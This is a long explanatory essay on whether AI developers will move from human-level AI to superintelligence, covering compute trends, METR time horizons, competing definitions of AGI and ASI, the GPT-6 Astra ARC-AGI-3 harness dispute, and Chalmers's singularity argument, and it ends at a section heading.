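# From human-level AI to superintelligence: why some researchers expect developers to go on

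## What do researchers mean when they say AI will move past human level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, means a general system far more capable than people in almost every domain. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher standard for ASI, requiring a system to outperform large organisations of humans. Researchers disagree about where both thresholds lie.

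Some of them expect the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) to pass through AGI on the way to ASI. That expectation bundles together three claims:

1. Nothing fixes machine ability at the human level.
2. Developers who reach that level will have reasons to go on.
3. They will also have the means, which is to say enough computing power, data and ideas to build something better.

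A person can accept any two of these claims and reject the third. Someone might think that brains are nowhere near a physical limit and that companies would love to go further, yet expect the money or the training data to run out. Someone else might accept that the engineering is possible but expect governments to forbid it. Moderate doubts also add up. For illustration, a reader who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together a chance of about 50%. People arguing about this subject fairly often establish one of the three and then treat the conclusion as settled.

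The claim that AI will move past human level doesn't specify when this will happen. Genewein and colleagues ask what happens after AGI, regardless of when anyone builds it, and they consider a plateau near human level a real possibility. The claim also doesn't imply that ASI would be all-powerful. They are not certain that such a system could cure ageing or repair the climate.

### From a 1951 lecture to company plans

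In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage. He was mostly arguing that machine intelligence would not stop at the human level, and he spent little time on who would build such machines or why.

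The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, stated the idea more precisely in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

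The argument has two gaps. Good starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so he doesn't explain how a system that only matches a person would become one. He also doesn't say how much better each new machine would be. If each round of redesign yields half the gain of the round before, the machines improve forever, but the total gain never reaches twice the first one. Researchers can now partly measure whether AI research follows this pattern.

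For decades this was a topic for philosophers and a few computer scientists. Genewein and colleagues write that over the last ten years human-level AI has gone from "far-fetched speculation" to something many of the largest AI organisations aim to build within the next decade. AI companies began to discuss the stage beyond it routinely soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. By 2026 the frontier companies were aiming to automate AI research itself, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

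### How OpenAI made GPT-4, and what developers have added since

GPT-4 is a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network calculates how much weight to give every earlier token and combines their information in those proportions. It repeats this through many layers, then outputs a probability for each possible next token.

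Most of what the model can do comes from pretraining. The developer feeds the network a huge amount of mostly human-written text, compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the network's weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The network learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming these in.

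OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. For GPT-4, the scores were based largely on which answers people preferred when they compared them. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or how much computation was used to train it.

In late 2024 this recipe seemed to be reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* describes the series of articles that then declared AI had hit a wall. Within weeks OpenAI had announced o3, which scored much better on several of the hardest technical tests after developers changed parts of the recipe other than model size.

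The largest change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model makes many attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that every major general-purpose model was trained this way by October 2025, and that the gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

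Developers also began using more test-time compute, meaning computation used while a model answers. GPT-4 normally began its answer at once, whereas OpenAI's o1, which appeared in late 2024, first writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning. Developers can also run many attempts and keep the best. The increase in test-time compute complements reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

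Developers also gave models tools and built the models into agents. An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software, often called scaffolding. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. An agent can work on a task for hours this way.

When one way of improving models slowed, developers found others, which is some evidence that progress doesn't depend on any single method. But the newer methods rely on answers that can be checked, and a lot of valuable work doesn't produce such answers.

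### Effective compute

Researchers often combine hardware and software progress into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, a developer with the same chips has three times as much effective compute as before.

Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year. Spending on computing hardware has risen about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Algorithmic efficiency, measured by how little computation suffices for a fixed level of performance, improves about threefold a year. Multiplied together:

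1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold a year, which would mean a factor of 1,000 in three years if the trends hold. The efficiency term is the uncertain one. They cite another estimate of sixfold a year, which would double the product to about 22.

Effective compute is an input, and ten times more of it doesn't make a model ten times as capable. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will grow steadily or exponentially as effective compute multiplies. Judging how far models have come since GPT-4 therefore requires measuring what they can do.

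### Time horizons

The best-known such measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR, 2025) sets out the method. METR times people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours. It then runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

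A horizon of 16 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, not that the model itself works for that long.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, rounds most of the figures in the series. METR's own value for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
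| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

An increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in roughly three years. That fits the 131-day doubling time since 2023 that METR (2026) calculated in January.

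The estimates at the top of the table are much less certain than those in the middle. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To make a precise estimate for a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated that warning.

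The earlier estimates have also changed. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, kept the tasks but varied the human times, for example by counting people's failed attempts. Doubling times shifted by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the slope of the trend deserves more trust than any single estimate.

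The slope of the time-horizon trend also needs some discounting, mainly in the early years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easier range, but the later rise does not.

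METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and a program can score them automatically, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart shows almost nothing about the wider economy because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample. That seems too strong when the chart is used to compare models on the same tasks, but it is a fair objection to reading "12 hours" as 12 hours of anybody's actual job.

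METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the update found that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but results were weaker where the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

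Figures from real work support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that take a human two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore have an even chance of success on tasks of around two to four hours or less, far below the benchmark readings. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's trend line badly overstates both present ability and its growth. He looks right about present ability in everyday research, but his argument about growth relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for the short period from June to October. Between March and October, the success rates at least doubled. Progress since GPT-4 is real on either measure, but using the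 benchmark trend to forecast when AI will complete months-long projects assumes that performance on messy work will improve at the same pace as performance on tidy work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test has a short useful life: early models score near zero, and a few years later the best ones score near full marks. The research institute Epoch AI gets round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many tests into one scale. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model *m* an ability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores through

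expected score = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Two AI models that never took the same test can then share a scale, so long as other models link their tests together. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores carry information.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Scores rose about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year since. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index. The same month, METR published a study of Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for the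 company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result covers one company on its own version of the scale, so it doesn't show that progress across the whole field has doubled in speed.

The ECI is built from test scores, so it shares the tests' bias towards questions with a definite answer. It also has no score that marks human level, because people differ from one another and a model can beat specialists on one test while failing an easier one. Time horizons use human hours as their unit, but no number of hours marks the point at which a system becomes AGI either.

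## Where does AGI end and superintelligence begin?

People who want a line between AGI and superintelligence have had to define one, because neither working hours nor test scores mark where human level ends. Their definitions disagree about which person a machine has to match, on which tasks, and whether it is compared with one human or with thousands. As a result, AGI arrived in 2023 by one definition, but by another it would have to match the best living experts at almost everything.

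### What each definition counts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work, and a system that only matched the average worker would not meet it.

*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), supports a measurable standard for AGI but sees two problems with basing it on economic value. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once it is deployed, so one that could do most jobs might not count as AGI while the law barred it from doing them.

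Their own scheme grades systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it covers. A system counts as "general" if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
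| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, toxicity detectors | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be ASI) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at some tasks. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is the closest match for most earlier definitions of AGI, but they place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

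The scheme does not specify which tasks a system must master, or what share of them. The paper suggests that the share should be very high but below 100%, since individual people have gaps too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in steps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of tests and any later revisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being rated. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines reliably with people. For now, placing a new model in the table is largely a matter of judgement.

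The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He attached no percentile to it, but he did distinguish three forms that it could take:

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
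- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outstrip any existing intellect across many general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom thought that any of these forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others. He expected quality superintelligence to be the most capable, because it could solve problems that speed or numbers alone could not solve in practice. On his account, a machine could be superintelligent even if a person could have had all the same thoughts, given enough time.

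Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI much more strictly in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He objects that people differ too much for there to be a "human level". His "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks autonomously, at or above the level of top experts, and keeps learning new skills. Aguirre, who argues against building such a system, admits that no single person has this kind of intelligence and that only a large group of top experts would have it collectively. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform humanity's collective expertise, and uses "human-competitive" for what many others call AGI.

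In a report published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein and colleagues by contrast define AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues. Their bar for ASI, though, is higher than any level in the levels table. Across virtually all areas of human activity, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. It would therefore have to beat several hundred thousand person-years of expert work in about a year.

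| Source | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | beats humans at most economically valuable work | not defined |
| Morris and colleagues | at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | beats every individual human over a wide range of tasks |
| Bostrom | not his subject | greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains |
| Aguirre | top-expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks | beats humanity's collective expertise |
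| Genewein and colleagues | roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks | beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts, faster |

Aguirre's full AGI is nearly what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. A forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within two years is therefore a much bolder claim if AGI means matching a median office worker than if it means matching the best specialist in every field.

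### A scale with no human mark on it

All these definitions compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without the comparison. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

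The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything observed and done so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, an exam or a job. It is a rule that gives the next observation and reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
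- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly do not.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit one about one in a million.
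- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. They also favor breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very well in one fairly complex environment, which carries little weight, and almost nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would outscore it by learning a little in almost every environment. The program would only need to keep a table of which actions had worked, take the best one 90% of the time and otherwise act at random.

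Since the weights add up to at most 1, every possible agent gets a score between 0 and 1, and a small improvement in any environment raises that score slightly. The measure therefore makes intelligence a continuum. The formula doesn't mention humans, who get a score like any other agent. Legg and Hutter weren't confident that the human score would be high, because so much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human senses. Genewein and colleagues use the continuum to justify keeping their thresholds rough. For their purposes, AGI and ASI only need to be far apart on the scale.

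AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is at the top of the scale. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, giving simpler ones more credence. After each observation, it updates those credences by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. A specialist can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent can earn a higher average reward across all the environments, weighted by AIXI's initial credences.

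Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, and even if K were known, the planning would take an impossible amount of computation. Researchers can write programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources to make steady gains. The theory gives "human level" no special status and places most conceivable agents far below the maximum, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to get from human level to higher levels.

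The measure has weaknesses even as theory. K depends on the choice of reference computer, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians often treat as negligible. But a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the choice could change how real agents rank. A more basic problem is that most computable environments are worlds nobody will ever care about. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, but would then lose many of AIXI's guarantees. That loss seems acceptable for practical purposes, although the restriction brings back the arguments about which tasks to include.

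### Hard cases

The researchers cited here agree that superhuman skill in one field is not superintelligence, so AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, are easy to classify. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at its one task and still call it narrow. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude both systems from ASI. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" also excludes them, and the Legg-Hutter formula would score them much as it scores Deep Blue.

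Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 counts as AGI. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that it and its rivals already did, because generality was what mattered and these models could discuss almost anything. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth without reliability isn't enough. They rated the leading models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on factual accuracy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also requires more than breadth. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it uses a psychological theory of human abilities to score models, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score below that. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had a point about the term's original meaning, since its early users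 wanted a contrast with narrow systems and GPT-4 is plainly not narrow. But a definition that GPT-4 meets is little help in studying what happens after AI reaches human level.

Suppose next that a company runs a million copies of a system that works like an average office employee. Each copy is AGI by the median standard. Whether the million together are a superintelligence depends on the task. They could check a country's tax returns in an afternoon, which no individual could do, but on a hard theorem, a million average people working separately might get no further than one. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of running instances, but together these must still outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. Bostrom's collective form also depends on organisation. Running many copies is therefore not enough, and whether good organisation could make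 them a superintelligence depends on how groups of AI systems work together. Running the copies a hundred times faster wouldn't settle the matter either, although there would then be some reason to call each copy a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Researchers disagree most about how to classify a machine that matches very good cardiologists, tax lawyers, structural engineers and members of every other profession, but never beats the best person in any of them. Morris and colleagues would call it Expert or Virtuoso AGI, and for Aguirre it would be full AGI if it matched the top experts. Genewein and colleagues say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. The word "humans" in most definitions is ambiguous here, because the machine would far exceed any one person across all domains taken together but would not exceed the best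 specialist in any one of them. For most practical purposes the first comparison seems more important, because no person or small team could have all that expertise.

If the comparison allows people to use any tools, including AI, the standard rises every time the tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out the absurd result that people could match ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. To prevent this, they limit people to the technology of 2010. They also consider calling a system ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They set this "human obsolescence" test aside because people might amplify their abilities with AI for a long time, and because someone still has to decide which results are worth having. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task.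 For a self-driving car, they say, the sensible comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids.

The 2010 rule sets a fixed standard, but nobody can run the comparison in practice, because it would mean assigning 30,000 experts to one problem for a decade and taking away their recent software. People would have to recognise ASI from indirect evidence, such as a machine quickly solving a series of problems on which whole research fields had made little progress.

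### The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 provided a practical case for testing these definitions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, made the narrower claim that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 test, with a score of 99.9%.

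The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the ARC-AGI-3 test, defines AGI by its ability to learn rather than by the work it can do or what it knows. On this definition, an AGI can acquire any skill that a human can, and as efficiently. The test puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that humans could solve every game.

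ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories so that they still fit. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers set, and at least 96.7% with the adapter at every setting.

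OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness for the poor results of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder explains that the model scored 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that using a standard harness without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

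OpenAI's launch table for Astra put its score of 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and that in a like-for-like comparison Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in one generation. But OpenAI said in July that Sol would have scored far higher with better settings, so the launch table exaggerated the jump.

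The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That median counted only players who had finished the level, so if anything it overstates how well people did.

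ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model was AGI. The games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. The foundation also thinks that a future AGI should solve them with the Standard harness. TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This conclusion is right even for someone who prefers the 99.9% figure, because Astra matched people at learning one kind of puzzle and every definition above requires breadth.

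Another standard for AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In October, a month after Astra's release, OpenAI's agents could finish only about a third of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, so they probably did not meet that standard.

Executives' statements about AGI are less informative than the headlines suggest, and it is hard to extract a consistent threshold from those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told an audience in New Delhi in February that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces the full exchange,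 which ends with him saying that AGI still needs "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". He has also suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central, and has called it "not a super useful term", according to Gizmodo.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, sounded more definite in March when he said, "I think we've achieved AGI." He was speaking in an interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, and the wider exchange weakens the claim. According to Lockwood, in *From Jensen Huang*, Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a company, and Huang said it was possible because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He was agreeing that an AI might briefly run a billion-dollar business, which is a much smaller claim than having AGI that can do most human work. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen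 Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted the remark with recent research papers that put AGI in the future.

### What is left of the line if ability is jagged

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks such disputes can't be resolved because "AGI" has always referred to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than one thing. This vagueness did no harm while every AI system was far from meeting any of the definitions, and people could use the word to indicate a general direction. If machines had then improved evenly across different abilities, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

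The best AI systems have uneven abilities, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These figures give some idea of the unevenness, though scores on different tests aren't directly comparable and 41% isn't necessarily below what a person would manage. Because of this unevenness, a system meets some definitions of AGI long before others. In Toner's view, the best systems are already past some people's definitions and well short of other people's.

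In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the meaning of AGI has changed. The term became popular among researchers who wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines after narrow successes such as Deep Blue. When robots kept failing at simple physical jobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Excluding physical tasks lowered the bar for AGI, although people often accuse sceptics of raising it each time a machine clears it.

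Mitchell also distrusts exams as evidence of a machine's abilities. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. She adds that if the definition of AGI shifts, laws and policies that mention it could apply differently.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in the same article, saying "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that one ability can come at the expense of another. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a good objection to the idea that a single faculty lies behind all mental work. It is a weaker objection to the definitions of AGI and ASI, which only require counting how many tasks a system does well. Legg and Hutter's score, for example, is an average of performance across environments,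 regardless of what produces that performance.

Jaggedness means that a system could become AGI without ever resembling an ordinary person. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI by the median standard requires doing at least as well as a median person at 95 of 100 cognitive tasks. A system beats every expert at 40 of them, roughly matches the median person at 30, and fails at the other 30, so it isn't yet AGI. If its developers then bring 25 of the failures up to the median, it becomes AGI and is already superhuman at 40 tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects on arrival.

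It would still be far from superintelligent, because experts would still beat it on 60 tasks. AGI and superintelligence are therefore distinct ideas, though neither has a precise boundary. A system that met the strict definition of ASI would also meet the performance requirements of every AGI definition in the table, but the reverse is not true. Toner still considers "superintelligence" a usable word because, she argues, today's systems are a long way from it, although one reader replied to her essay that misleading definitions of that term had begun to appear too.

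Toner recommends that predictions about AI's effects on the world name a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This is good advice, because a system might take over AI research while still failing at enough ordinary tasks to miss the median standard. The push towards superintelligence would then begin before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

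## Is there any reason for machine ability to level off at the human level?

Even if AI systems take over AI research, they might stop improving at about the level of the people who built them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) considered whether there is such a limit. He restated I. J. Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

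### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as the average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
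4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes an important condition, "absent defeaters".

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. That simulation would be AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The evolutionary argument seems weaker, since people would be here to discuss it even if evolution had produced intelligence only by rare luck.

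Some philosophers deny that a simulated brain would understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but engineers could presumably build machines that use them too. Chalmers sees little evidence for the remaining view, that a non-physical mind steers the brain, though he doesn't consider the matter closed.

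The second premise is the step from human-level machines to more intelligent ones. Chalmers defends it with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if its users can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software isn't extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

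Developers built GPT-4 and its successors with machine learning, a method they have already extended several times, for example with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. This makes the premise seem more plausible than it did in 2010, when Chalmers thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms.

The premise still passes over the gap between AI, which only has to match the average person, and AI+, which has to beat the best one. Improving an average system once makes it only slightly better than average, so the method has to stay extendible across the whole human range, and Chalmers doesn't show that it would. He does ask whether human intelligence might lie at a limit. If it were the highest level any system could reach, it would be a surprising coincidence that evolution got there only recently. Human intelligence might instead be a local peak, with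 no easy path upwards. Chalmers answers that intelligence can vary in so many ways that a dead end in all of them is unlikely, and that designers can jump to a distant, promising design instead of reaching it in small steps.

The third premise depends on the claim that a more intelligent system is a proportionately better designer of intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He thinks this claim is the most promising one to dispute, since the gains might shrink from one machine to the next, as they might in Good's version. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, and gives the example of Turing, who helped to invent the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. A single example from one species is weak support. But rejecting the third premise would show only that machines might level off somewhere above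 people, because AI+ is already past the human level.

### What could stop it anyway

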